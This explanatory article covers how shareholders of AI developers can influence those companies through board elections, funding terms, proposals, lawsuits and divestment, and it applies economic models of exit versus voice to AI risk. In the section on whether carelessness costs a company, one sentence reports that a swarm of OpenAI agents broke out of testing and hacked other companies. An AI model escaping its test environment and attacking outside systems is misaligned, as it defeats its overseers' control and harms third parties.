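# Shareholder engagement and investor activism on AI risk

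## What powers does a shareholder have over an AI company?

In shareholder engagement on AI risk, part-owners of artificial intelligence companies try to make those companies more careful. These shareholders include rich individuals who backed AI laboratories early, pension funds that own shares in nearly every large listed company, and campaigners with a few thousand dollars of stock. Some worry about privacy or disinformation, and others about catastrophic AI risk, which is mass harm from AI through misuse or loss of human control.

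Most shareholders only want a return. A smaller group holds AI shares as a hedge. A translator who expects to lose work to software might buy stock in the firms that make it, so that a rising share price makes up for falling wages. Neither kind of owner needs the company to behave differently, and either could hold the shares for thirty years without voting. An investor who buys for influence needs some power over the people in charge, and may accept a lower return to get it. In practice these motives mix, and they sometimes conflict. Someone who invested in a laboratory to restrain it, and whose stake is now worth fifty times as much, has a strong financial reason not to restrain it.

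A shareholder's powers depend mostly on the law of the state where the company is incorporated. For large American companies, that is usually Delaware. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter gives the board of directors the power to manage the corporation, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. A shareholder therefore has no right to halt a training run or delay a product, and can only use her powers to influence the board or bypass it.

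### Choosing the board

Shareholders' strongest power is their binding vote on who the directors are. They normally elect directors at an annual meeting, and in Delaware the holders of a majority of the voting shares can generally remove any director, or the whole board, without giving a reason. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive. *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026) quotes the Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk on the usual arrangement, in which the board decides whether to remove a chief executive and a controlling shareholder relies on its power to replace the board.

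Even a shareholder with most of the votes acts indirectly, through the board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the company's directors, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the prospectus gives the trust no direct power to dismiss the chief executive.

Delaware law lets a company slow shareholders' power to replace the board by dividing its directors into two or three groups with staggered terms. On a board of nine in three groups, three seats come up each year, so a majority holder needs two annual meetings to take control. Unless the charter provides otherwise, shareholders can remove those directors early only for cause. A charter may also reserve some seats for one class of shares, in which case only that class can remove those directors without cause.

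An investor with 1% of the votes cannot do any of this alone. She can nominate rival candidates for the board and ask other shareholders to vote for them, but this process, called a proxy contest, usually costs millions of dollars in lawyers, advisers and mailings at a large company. If her candidate wins, that director has only one vote among many. Delaware law allows a company's charter to give a particular director more votes than the others, which might help an investor concerned about safety, but she would have to negotiate for this before investing.

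### Terms agreed in a private funding round

That bargaining happens while a company is private. A young AI developer raises money in rounds, each with its own contracts, and a lead investor can make its investment conditional on special rights. It may ask for a board seat, or for an observer seat, which lets its representative attend meetings and read the board papers. It may also ask for vetoes, so that the company needs its consent before selling itself, changing its charter or issuing shares that rank ahead of the investor's. The most modest request is for information rights, which entitle the investor to regular accounts and budgets.

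Courts will enforce the rights that investors negotiate in a funding round, but only investors whose money the company wants badly enough can get them. When several funds compete for a place in the round, the founders can pick the one that asks for least. The standard vetoes protect investors' financial interests, so an investor who wanted a say over the release of a dangerous model would have to negotiate a clause that ordinary venture contracts do not contain.

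Investors also tend to lose these rights over time. If a company issues as many new shares as it already had, a 20% stake becomes a 10% stake, and the investor can lose its board seat because contracts often tie the seat to a minimum holding. Most of the remaining rights typically end when the company lists on a stock exchange.

### Directors and observers

Each director has a vote on the board's decisions. Under Delaware's default rules, a majority of the directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, four directors can hold a meeting and three of them can make a decision, so a single director can have more than one seventh of the voting power at a meeting.

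A board observer has no vote and doesn't count towards the quorum, so she has little power to stop a decision. Delaware's provisions on boards don't provide for observers. The investor's contract creates the role and sets its limits, and it usually lets the company send the observer out of the room when the board takes legal advice or discusses a matter in which the investor has a conflict of interest. The observer owes the company no fiduciary duty, which means she doesn't have to put its interests ahead of her own or her employer's. She owes only what she has promised by contract, chiefly confidentiality. Some investors prefer the role because it gives them information and a chance to argue their case with much less legal exposure than a director has.

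An investor who nominates a director can't lawfully dictate her vote. A director owes duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders as a whole, whoever nominated her. If she votes as the investor instructs, she gives up the independent judgement that the office requires, and if the instruction serves the investor at the company's expense, she breaches her duty of loyalty. The investor can choose someone whose views it knows, try to persuade her, and decline to nominate her again.

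A director nominated by a cautious fund cannot vote to slow the company down just because the fund wants her to. She has to believe that slowing down is good for the company, perhaps because an accident would bring lawsuits and drive away customers. That argument is much easier to make when the company itself would bear the damage than when outsiders would.

Conflicts also arise when an investor does business with the company, as cloud providers do with AI laboratories. Delaware law protects such a deal from challenge if it is fair, if disinterested shareholders approve it, or if the directors know the material facts about the conflict and a majority of the disinterested directors approve it in good faith. The investor's nominee on the board can therefore do little to help with the contracts the investor may care about most.

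Directors have more discretion at a public benefit corporation. The Delaware Code requires them to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic has this form, and OpenAI adopted it in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI files paperwork for IPO, capping wave of 3 mega debuts*. The board may lawfully give up profit for safety, but outsiders cannot make it do so, because the directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of that benefit. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and the Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023) requires them to hold, together, at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million of stock if that is less. At OpenAI, still private and valued at $852 billion in June 2026,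 2% came to roughly $17 billion. At Anthropic, worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), listing lowered the threshold from about $22 billion to $2 million.

### Proposals, protest votes and private talks

Investors in listed companies mostly have weaker powers. The best known is the shareholder proposal, a request that a shareholder puts to a vote at the annual meeting. A federal rule determines who may file a proposal and which ones the company may leave out. Filing requires only a modest holding, kept for some time, and a few hundred words of text, plus legal help if the company objects. Because the law leaves management to the board, proposers usually request action, often a report, rather than order it, and the board may ignore even a proposal that passes. Shareholders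 can bind a company by amending its bylaws, but only within limits.

State law can make it much harder to file a shareholder proposal. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, owns the AI developer xAI. The Standard's *SpaceX IPO gives Musk sweeping power and curbs shareholder rights*, a Reuters report, describes a new Texas rule under which a SpaceX shareholder needs $1 million of stock or 3% of the company to force a vote. Without such a threshold, a small shareholder can win substantial support. In an example from the same report, a proposal from Newground Social Investment, a Seattle wealth manager, won 49% of the vote at Tesla.

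Voting against a sitting director is easier still. Any shareholder with a vote can do it on the ordinary ballot, though persuading others to join takes work. These votes seldom remove anyone. By default, a director who runs unopposed is elected if she receives any votes at all. Many large companies have a policy that a director who fails to win a majority must offer to resign, and Delaware lets a company make that resignation irrevocable in advance, but the other directors commonly decide whether to accept it. A protest vote puts pressure on an individual, whose reputation may suffer if, for example, 30% of votes go against her as chair of the risk committee, whereas a proposal on AI oversight criticises the company in general.

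Private engagement means letters, calls and meetings in which an investor asks a company to change its conduct. Anyone can write, but companies give their time to large holders. Engagement takes staff time, and nothing said in a meeting binds the company unless it signs something. Before SpaceX listed in June 2026, a group of fund overseers sent it a letter objecting, among other things, to "controlled company" status, which exempts a company with one dominant voter from stock-exchange rules on independent directors. According to Fortune (2026), Musk adopted the designation anyway, and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 1, kept it. A letter sent on June 9 repeated the objection and cited the principle of "one share, one vote", which the Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) has long held. Such letters carry weight when the sender can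 follow them with action the company wants to avoid, but these senders could not outvote Musk, who held more than four fifths of the votes.

### Going to court

A court judgment binds a company more firmly than any advisory vote. Shareholders can sue for their own losses, or bring a derivative suit, in which they sue directors or officers on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Lawyers often work for a share of the recovery, so the shareholder may pay little. A shareholder in an ordinary Delaware company doesn't need many shares to bring a derivative suit, because the law sets no minimum holding, according to a casebook on H2O, an open library of legal teaching texts. Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company* describes a Tesla investor with nine shares who persuaded a court to cancel Musk's $56 billion pay package from 2018. An appeal restored it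 in late 2025.

That case concerned pay, where judges look hard at conflicts of interest. Releasing a risky AI model is a business decision, and courts defer to directors on such decisions if they informed themselves and acted in good faith, which is why lawsuits come so far down the list. The Delaware Code also fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers or from carefully chosen experts. If a safety team wrongly told the board that a model was fit for release, and the board believed it, a shareholder would struggle to hold the directors liable. She would have a better chance if they had taken a bribe or ignored a warning they knew to be serious, so lawsuits are better at punishing disloyalty than at making directors cautious.

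Companies can also limit shareholders' ability to sue. SpaceX, a Texas corporation, uses a state law to block suits by shareholders who together hold less than 3% of its stock, a stake worth about $53 billion at its offer price. It also sends other disputes to arbitration and bars class actions. Nobody has yet tested the arrangement, but Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* reports that lawyers are certain someone will challenge it.

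### Selling, and the funds that cannot

Anyone with listed shares can sell them at almost no cost, but selling doesn't oblige anyone to act. The buyer gets the votes and may well care less about safety than the seller did. A mass exit could lower the share price, which would hurt a company that pays its staff in stock or needs to raise capital, but one investor selling shares in a trillion-dollar company barely moves the price. Early backers often can't sell when they want to. Contracts commonly restrict sales of private shares, and most existing Anthropic shareholders agreed to wait up to 180 days after its listing before selling all of their shares.

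Index funds face a different obstacle to selling in protest because their customers pay them to match an index. An index fund copies a published list of companies, such as the S&P 500 or the Nasdaq-100, and typically holds each in proportion to its market value. If one AI company made up 5% of an index, a $100 billion fund following that index would hold $5 billion of the company's stock. If the fund's managers sold it all, kept the cash, and the price then rose 40%, the fund would trail its index by two percentage points. Index funds also have to buy newly listed developers if their index adds them. Anthropic, for example, could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 after fifteen trading days.

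Fund managers who choose which shares to buy feel some of the same pressure. Law professor Ann Lipton told Reuters, in the report The Standard carried, that most portfolio managers would find it very difficult not to buy SpaceX, because anyone without it would look bad if the price soared. Shareholders who cannot sensibly sell are left with voting and talking to the company.

### When votes do not follow shares

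How much influence those votes carry depends on the share structure. Many technology companies have dual-class shares, where one class, usually held by the founders, carries more votes per share than the other. In a company with 100 shares, for example, the founders might hold ten shares with ten votes each, and the public ninety with one vote each. The founders would then cast 100 of the 190 votes, about 53%, with a tenth of the shares. If two thirds of the public's votes went to a proposal the founders opposed, it would receive 60 of the 190 votes, less than 32%, and it would fail even if every public shareholder voted for it. But the founders would lose their majority if they sold one share and it converted to an ordinary one, as super-voting shares commonly do, because they would then hold 90 votes against the public's 91.

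In 2025, Musk was asking for more power at Tesla, which has a single share class. He said he wanted enough control to steer the company, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy". At SpaceX, only holders of the ten-vote shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and he holds around 94% of those shares. SpaceX's *S-1/A#2* put his share of all votes after the offering at about 82.4%.

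The table shows shareholders' powers at the main American developers in late 2026. Microsoft and Amazon are the only ones where outside shareholders could outvote everyone else if enough of them agreed, because each share carries one vote and no holder has a majority.

| Developer | Listed or private | Who holds voting control |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Listed | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through super-voting shares |
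| Meta | Listed | Mark Zuckerberg, through super-voting shares |
| Microsoft | Listed | No single holder |
| Amazon | Listed | No single holder |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Listed since June 2026 | Elon Musk, with about 82% of votes |
| Anthropic | Listed since November 2026 | Seven co-founders, with 50.1% of general votes; the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors |
| OpenAI | Private; filed confidentially in June 2026 for a possible listing | The OpenAI nonprofit |

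## Can shareholder pressure reduce the harm a company does?

Shareholder votes restrain a company only if the people who hold them want restraint. An AI developer that hurries may earn more, so investors who bought shares for the return need a reason to ask it to slow down. Some arguments for doing so appeal to the company's own profits, some to the rest of the investor's portfolio, and some to the investor's conscience.

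### When carelessness costs the company

The argument from the company's own profits has four premises:

1. Careless development makes accidents more likely.
2. Accidents cost the developer money, through damages, lost customers and delay.
3. Those expected costs are larger than what the developer saves by being careless.
4. Managers, left alone, give the costs too little weight.

If all four hold, even a shareholder who wants nothing but a higher return should press for more care.

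Events in 2026 support the claim that accidents cost developers money. OpenAI temporarily paused the training of new models after a swarm of its agents broke out of testing and hacked other companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited safety concerns when he ruled out a stock-market listing that year, according to Reuters' *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026). Early investors who hoped to sell at the listing had to wait.

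It is much harder to show that carelessness costs a developer more than it saves. A developer pays only for the harm that courts, customers and regulators make it pay for. Suppose carelessness saves the developer $2 billion and brings a 1% chance of an accident that does $500 billion of damage, of which the developer would pay $50 billion. Its expected payout is $500 million, so it expects to gain $1.5 billion from carelessness, while everyone else expects to lose $4.5 billion. Limited liability widens the gap, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a developer worth $1 trillion did $5 trillion of damage, the victims would bear at least $4 trillion of it.

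If managers already aim for the highest share price and judge the risks well, shareholder pressure adds nothing. It helps only where managers misjudge the danger, or where their pay rewards something else, such as this year's sales. Outside investors rarely know more than the company does about its own models. Profit is therefore a fair reason for them to ask what precautions a developer takes, but a poor reason to tell it what to release.

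### The universal owner

A universal owner is an investor so diversified that it bears much of the harm one of its companies does to the others. It therefore has a reason to object to that harm even when the company doesn't have to pay for it. Suppose a pension fund owns 2% of an AI developer and 2% of every other company. The developer is considering a risky release that would earn it $1 billion and cost the other companies $3 billion in expectation (the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). The fund would gain $20 million on its shares in the developer and lose an expected $60 million on its other holdings, so it should oppose the release even if it cares only about its members' pensions.

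The result depends on how much of the developer an investor owns relative to other companies. A fund with 6% of the developer and 2% of the rest would gain $60 million and lose $60 million, so it would have no financial reason to vote either way. A founder who owned 15% of the developer and very little else would gain $150 million and lose almost nothing. Founders with voting control usually have most of their wealth in a single company, so this argument persuades them least.

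The fund's losses also depend on who suffers the harm. If the $3 billion falls on households, through fraud or injury, rather than on companies the fund owns, the fund keeps its $20 million and loses little. The fund may also lose money when society isn't harmed. If the release shifts $3 billion from slower competitors' profits to customers through lower prices, the fund still loses $60 million, though the public is no worse off. A universal owner therefore has a financial reason to oppose competition as well as accidents, so its interests only partly match the public's.

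### Shareholders who care about more than money

Many investors would give up some return to avoid doing harm. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) argue that a company with such owners should serve their welfare, which includes their concern for other people, even when this doesn't maximize the value of the shares.

Repairing a harm often costs shareholders much more than avoiding it would have cost the company. In those cases, it doesn't work to let the company make as much money as it can and leave shareholders to do good with their dividends. For example, Trinity Church in New York tried to stop Walmart from selling magazines for automatic weapons. Walmart could simply decline to stock them, whereas the church could hardly have bought them all back. The same problem arises with AI, because shareholders can't use their dividends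 to recall a model once someone has published it for anyone to download.

Hart and Zingales propose shareholder votes on company policy as one way to find out what the owners want. Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits* makes the case for holding these votes even when only some shareholders care about more than profit. If most care only about profit, they will vote down costly proposals and nothing will change. If enough of them care about a social aim, the company can pursue it with their consent. This also answers the economist Milton Friedman's worry that managers would spend shareholders' money on their own causes.

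### Why voting can do what selling cannot

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, modeled this idea mathematically and compared two strategies, "voice" (voting or engagement) and "exit" (selling the shares or boycotting the products). In their pollution example, each firm can stay dirty and do harm *h* to the world, or pay a fixed cost *d* to become clean. Becoming clean is worthwhile for society when *h* is greater than *d*.

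Broccardo and colleagues assume that everyone knows both numbers, and that the harm is spread so thinly across the world that no single investor feels it. In their model, each of *r* investors owns the same small fraction, 1/*r*, of every firm. When making decisions, an investor gives other people's welfare a weight λ (lambda) between 0, meaning she is purely selfish, and 1, meaning she values a stranger's dollar as much as her own. Shareholders hold a binding vote on whether the firm becomes clean, and each votes as if her vote will decide the result.

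If the firm becomes clean, she loses her share of the cost, *d*/*r*. Everyone else gains *h* and pays the rest of the cost. She therefore votes for the clean technology if

λ × [*h* − (1 − 1/*r*) × *d*] > *d*/*r*

As the number of investors grows, *d*/*r* shrinks towards zero and the condition becomes *h* > *d* for any λ above zero. A diversified shareholder who cares even slightly about strangers then votes as a benevolent planner would, because doing so costs her almost nothing.

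Broccardo and colleagues consider the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could either incinerate a toxic substance called PFOA or release it into the Ohio River. Incineration would have cost $19 million, and the pollution did about $350 million of harm. DuPont didn't incinerate it. The Bronfman family then owned about 20% of the company, so its share of the cost would have been $3.8 million. A family in that position would vote for incineration only if it valued strangers' welfare at more than about 1% of its own. Someone with a diversified portfolio of $500,000 would give up 19 cents for a social gain of $331 million. The calculation is hypothetical, and Broccardo and colleagues have no evidence that the Bronfmans took any part in the decision.

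Economists often welcome large shareholders because these shareholders have a reason to monitor managers. But when a company harms outsiders, a large shareholder can make the harm worse by putting too much weight on profit.

A shareholder vote also works rather like a tax. If a majority chooses the clean technology, every shareholder pays for it, including those who voted against it, so none can benefit while leaving the others to pay.

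Selling shares does not have this feature. When some investors sell a dirty firm's shares, others buy them at a slightly lower price. In the model, if 10% of investors refuse to hold dirty firms and becoming clean costs $19 million, market values fall by only $1.9 million, and fewer than 10% of firms become clean. Each seller also accepts a lower return on what she buys instead. With DuPont's figures, nobody sells and no firm becomes clean unless some investors value strangers' welfare at least 4% as much as their own, enough to give up 19 cents for a social gain of $4.70. All firms become clean only if every investor is at least that generous.

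Selling shares can also push firms into changes that cost more than they are worth. A seller may be tempted to buy back shares in dirty firms, which are more profitable, once the firms have decided whether to change. If others expect her to do this, her threat to sell loses its force.

Exit works better than voting when most shareholders are purely selfish. They would vote down every costly proposal, whereas sales by a determined minority might change a few firms. Exit campaigns also attract more publicity, since each sale by a well-known investor is news, while a shareholder vote gets press coverage twice at most. Broccardo and colleagues add that workers can also use exit by refusing to join a harmful firm, and that this probably works best where skilled staff are hard to replace. AI researchers seem to be a good example of such staff.

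### Where the model breaks down

Shareholders seldom get a binding vote like the one in the model. Broccardo and colleagues accept that engagement can't work where one person holds most of the votes, as at Facebook, or where the firm is private. They add that founders who expect such pressure may write charters that prevent it, for instance by creating dual-class shares. SpaceX's share structure is what the model would predict, though Musk may have had other reasons for it.

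Somebody also has to pay to put a proposal on the ballot, and a small shareholder has little reason to. Broccardo and colleagues imagine a "green fund" that charges investors a fee and spends it on proposals. If a proposal at DuPont had cost $1 million, an investor would have joined the fund only if her λ, the weight she puts on other people's welfare, was above 0.003. That threshold is low, but far higher than the one for voting. Nobody would join unless a majority of shareholders were likely to back the proposal.

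Most people now own shares through funds, which vote for them. A fund can ask its clients what they want, let them vote themselves, or advertise a voting policy that clients can choose. But American rules require managers to vote in their clients' best interests, and a manager who reads this as financial interest alone can't support a proposal that costs money. In *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales want to replace shareholder value with shareholder welfare as the standard.

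Shareholders can also vote too cautiously. The result holds only if they count what other people lose from the change as well as the harm it prevents. A shareholder who weighed every danger of new AI models but ignored the patients they might help would vote against releases that do more good than harm.

### How the arguments fare with AI

The most serious difficulty is the assumption that everyone knows the size of the harm. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that within six to twelve months AI agents could be capable of taking over the whole internet and doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Los Angeles Times reported that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called doomsday scenarios totally unfounded. Two equally generous shareholders would vote in opposite ways if one believed Amodei and the other believed Huang.

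Human extinction is even harder for shareholders to weigh, because share prices can't reflect the risk. A trader who sells because she expects extinction has no time left to spend the proceeds. An investor can still make her own estimate. Broccardo and colleagues put the American stock market at $48 trillion. If an AI release carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, shareholders as a whole would lose $48 billion in expectation, and a purely selfish universal owner should oppose it even if it earned the developer $10 billion. At one in a million, the expected loss would be $48 million and the same owner should support it. The vote therefore depends on a probability that nobody can check against a market price. The calculation also leaves out the investor's own life and everybody else's, which a shareholder who cares about more than money would presumably put first.

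If one developer holds back, a rival may also take its sales. This can't happen in the pollution model, where a clean firm produces as much as a dirty one. But suppose the pension fund that owns 2% of everything faces an 80% chance that, if the developer holds back, a rival will make the same release and do the same harm. Restraint then prevents only a fifth of the expected harm. If the fund also owns 2% of the rival, it gives up $20 million at the first company, expects $16 million from the second and avoids $12 million of expected losses elsewhere. Its expected net gain is $8 million, compared with $40 million without the rival.

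If the fund can't own the rival, perhaps because the rival is private or Chinese, the fund doesn't get the $16 million and restraint leaves it $8 million worse off. A universal owner's best response is to ask every developer it owns for the same restraint at once, but it can't do this with developers it doesn't own.

Fund managers have weaker reasons to act than the people whose money they manage. If a reckless release damages the whole market, all diversified funds suffer alike, and a manager judged against her competitors keeps her place in the rankings. If she stops the release, her competitors benefit as much as she does, but only she has paid for the campaign. Short review periods make this worse. A practice that raises profits now and carries a 2% chance of disaster each year has a better than 80% chance of going ten years without one, and many managers don't keep their jobs that long.

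Small shareholders face the same free-rider problem. In the original example, stopping the release saves shareholders as a whole $2 billion and the pension fund $40 million. If a $5 million campaign raised the chance of success by ten percentage points, it would be worth $200 million to all shareholders but only $4 million to the fund. No fund of that size would pay for it alone, though two could profitably split the cost. Someone with $500,000 in the market would expect to gain about $2 from the campaign, which is less than the time needed to read about it is worth.

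### AI shares on 14 September 2026

Amodei made his prediction about the internet in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on Saturday 12 September 2026. In it he asked the industry to slow the improvement of its models, and Altman and Musk said they agreed. Share prices on the Monday give a rough idea of how much investors thought a slowdown would cost them. Most of the closing figures below come from a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *AI Leaders Are Calling for a Slowdown*. Nvidia's comes from dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026), and the software index's comes from RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026).

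| Shares | Change on the day |
|---|---|
| PHLX Semiconductor Index (chip companies) | −5.9% |
| Nvidia | −3.4% |
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −0.5% |
| Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta | +2% or more each |
| Dow Jones U.S. Software Index | +3.3% |
| CrowdStrike (cybersecurity) | +14% |

An investor with $500,000 in an S&P 500 fund lost about $2,400, while the same amount spread across the chip index lost about $29,500. This roughly fits the universal-owner argument. Talk of restraint hurt investors who had concentrated on one part of the industry, while diversified investors lost little. Some of their holdings, such as CrowdStrike, gained from the alarm.

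But the essay was only one of several concerns for investors. Oil prices and bond yields were high, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. RTTNews attributed the day's moves in the wider market largely to oil. The chip index was also still up 84% over the year, and after such a large rise many holders may have wanted an excuse to take profits.

Analysts also doubted that a slowdown would happen. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis told the Los Angeles Times that there would be no material slowdown. If investors thought a slowdown had only a 10% chance of happening, a 5.9% fall would be consistent with their expecting it to erase more than half the chipmakers' value. The small fall in share prices therefore doesn't show that real restraint would cost investors little.

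Shares in Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta rose even though these companies are developing AI themselves. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, reports two views of what a slowdown would mean for them. Gil Luria of the investment bank D.A. Davidson argued that if progress slows, the big cloud companies can stop building data centres and collect the returns on those they already have. The analyst Dan Ives expected companies such as Meta to use the time to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. If Luria is right, Microsoft's shareholders could gain from a general slowdown and might even vote for one. But if Ives is right, they would gain only if a rival slowed down and Microsoft didn't. Both views are consistent with a rise in the share price, so the day's trading doesn't show which is correct.

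Anthropic and OpenAI were still private, so nobody could see what their investors thought a slower pace would cost. SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI, was the nearest substitute, and its shares fell 11%. That fall is hard to interpret because SoftBank's investors learned at the same time that OpenAI would not list in 2026.

### The record outside AI

Studies of other industries support the view of Broccardo and colleagues that selling shares rarely does much. Broccardo and colleagues cite research that found the campaign to divest from apartheid South Africa had no effect on the share prices of South African companies. A 2021 study detected no change in a company's value when it joined or left a leading socially responsible index. Consumer boycotts have a better record. One researcher examined 90 boycotts in the United States between 1970 and 1980 and found that 24 at least partly achieved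 their aim, though bad publicity may have contributed more than lost sales.

Broccardo and colleagues cite Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2015) and Barko, Cremers and Renneboog (2022), who found that private engagement by socially responsible funds was effective. Most AI investors do something closer to private engagement than to a binding vote, but it is difficult to know how much of the effect the investors caused. A fund with a small staff has good reason to approach companies that are likely to agree. If it approaches 100 companies and 30 do as it asks, but 20 of those would have done so anyway, the fund changed what ten companies did. Researchers also depend on the funds' own records, since hardly anyone else knows the conversations took place.

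The effect of shareholder pressure on pollution is relatively easy to check because factories report what they emit. Naaraayanan and colleagues (2021) used data on individual plants and found that firms cut their toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions after environmental activists targeted them with shareholder proposals. This is better evidence than a company's promise or an investor's account of a meeting. It is still limited because activists choose their targets, and those firms may already have been under pressure from regulators or neighbours who would have forced the same cuts. AI has no equivalent of a plant's emissions report, so researchers doing a similar study of AI companies would first have to decide what to measure.

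Votes are the easiest outcome to count, but they measure support for a proposal rather than its results. The share of environmental and social proposals that won a majority rose from 3% in 2016 to 12% in 2020, and reached 20% at meetings held in the first half of 2021. Selection also affects these figures. Proponents often withdraw a proposal when the company agrees to part of it, so the proposals that reach a vote are those on which the company refused to compromise.

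In the best-known campaign of that period, a small investment firm called Engine No. 1 won seats on the board of the oil company ExxonMobil in 2021 by persuading much larger shareholders to vote for its candidates. The firm made a financial case as well as a climate one, so funds with a strict view of their duty to investors could support it. ExxonMobil also had no controlling founder who could outvote them. One victory can't show how often such campaigns succeed, and people remember this one largely because it did. The election of new directors also doesn't prove that the company pollutes less. To show that, a researcher would have to estimate how much ExxonMobil would have polluted under its old board, given the same swings in the oil price.

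## What influence did early backers gain at DeepMind and OpenAI?

Engine No. 1 had to persuade ExxonMobil's largest shareholders before it could put anyone on the board. People who fund a young laboratory can ask for a seat directly, while the founders still need their money. Funders who feared advanced AI gained access to DeepMind and OpenAI through early funding. They bought shares in DeepMind and made a donation to OpenAI, which was then purely a nonprofit.

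### Tallinn's stake in DeepMind

Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at most intellectual tasks. Some of their investors mainly liked the demonstrations. The financial news site Blockworks, drawing on Sebastian Mallaby's book about the company, describes a system that learned to play Atari games using only the pixels on the screen and the score. Many potential investors had grown up with those games. Founders Fund, the venture firm of PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, invested early. Elon Musk also bought shares, and later said he had wanted to keep an eye on the technology rather than earn a return.

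Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype, had the most developed plan. Kahn (2020) wrote in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity* that Tallinn had arguably done more about the danger from AI than any other technology investor. Tallinn was sceptical at first, but according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he changed his mind in March 2009 after four hours in an airport restaurant with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that AI could destroy humanity. Tallinn then invested more than $100 million in more than 100 startups. He told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn’t care", but he later judged that this strategy had failed.

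The strategy works only if a company has more willing investors than it needs. Suppose a laboratory wants $20 million and several funds are willing to provide it. If an investor worried about AI risk supplies $2 million of that, the laboratory grows no faster than it would have anyway, but someone who cares about safety now holds $2 million of its shares, with the votes and access to the founders that come with them. If nobody else would have provided that $2 million, the investment speeds up the work the investor fears.

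DeepMind didn't always have more willing investors than it needed. Hassabis was counting on its third large funding round to raise $65 million, but when it was almost complete, Founders Fund broke a promise to invest $10 million. Blockworks reports that he found a replacement at the last moment and that DeepMind came close to missing its payroll. Tallinn's fund invested in the second and third rounds, but not the first. While Hassabis was looking for the missing $10 million, the other investors' money was probably keeping the company going rather than crowding out others.

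Tallinn has also accepted a criticism of his strategy that applies even when a round is full. Each worried investor may reason, correctly, that someone else would write the cheque if he didn't, but if all of them refused, the company might struggle to raise the money. Under functional decision theory, roughly, a person should choose as if he were setting the policy for everyone who reasons as he does. An investor would then have to ask what would happen if all the worried investors stayed away, which is much harder to answer than whether his own cheque matters.

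Tallinn says his fund ended up with about 1% of DeepMind. That was far too little to elect a director or block a decision. Semafor calls him a board member but doesn't say when he served or name any decision he changed. With such a small stake, he probably owed his seat to the confidence of the founders or larger investors. A director can argue with the founders at every meeting, and that may have given him more influence than his shareholder votes, though nobody outside the boardroom can measure it.

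### What survived the sale to Google

Hassabis was short of money and reconsidered other ways to fund the research, and in 2014 he and the other shareholders sold DeepMind to Google. A small investor can rarely stop such a sale, because venture contracts commonly contain a "drag-along" clause, which lets the holders of most of the shares force everyone else to sell on the same terms.

The sale to Google ended whatever formal power the early investors had. As the only shareholder, Google alone could choose DeepMind's directors. If Google paid $500 million, which is within the range newspapers reported, a 1% stake brought in $5 million. A former shareholder could spend that on safety research or invest it in another laboratory, but he no longer had a say at DeepMind. If he had bought Google shares with it, he would have owned a tiny part of a company whose founders controlled the votes.

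DeepMind's founders tried to keep some control. Newspapers reported in 2014 that the founders had made an ethics board a condition of the sale to Google. Futurism, summarising an article in *1843* magazine, credits Hassabis with putting safeguards and ethical review boards in place at the time of the sale. These arrangements might leave Hassabis and his team in control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. Neither account credits Tallinn or any other investor, though investors may have encouraged the idea.

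DeepMind declined to say who sat on the ethics board, so it is hard to judge how often the board met or whether it changed anything. In 2017 the company opened a separate research unit on the ethics of AI, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an adviser. Such a unit can publish useful work, but it cannot replace a board that can overrule managers.

The former shareholders would have struggled to enforce a promise of an ethics board even if they had it in writing. A court would usually ask what loss they had suffered, and people who have sold their shares lose no money when an ethics board fails to meet. The founders and senior researchers were better placed to hold Google to the promise because they could resign, and their skill was much of what Google had bought.

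DeepMind's managers spent years asking Google for more independence. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report on how the talks ended. The managers had suggested several arrangements, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those used by nonprofit groups. Google's parent, Alphabet, called off the negotiations in late April 2021. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

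Alphabet had an obvious reason to refuse, since under a nonprofit structure it might have kept paying for the laboratory while someone else decided what to do with the results. The managers could have left, but they would have needed another backer rich enough to pay for their computers, and that backer would probably have wanted control too.

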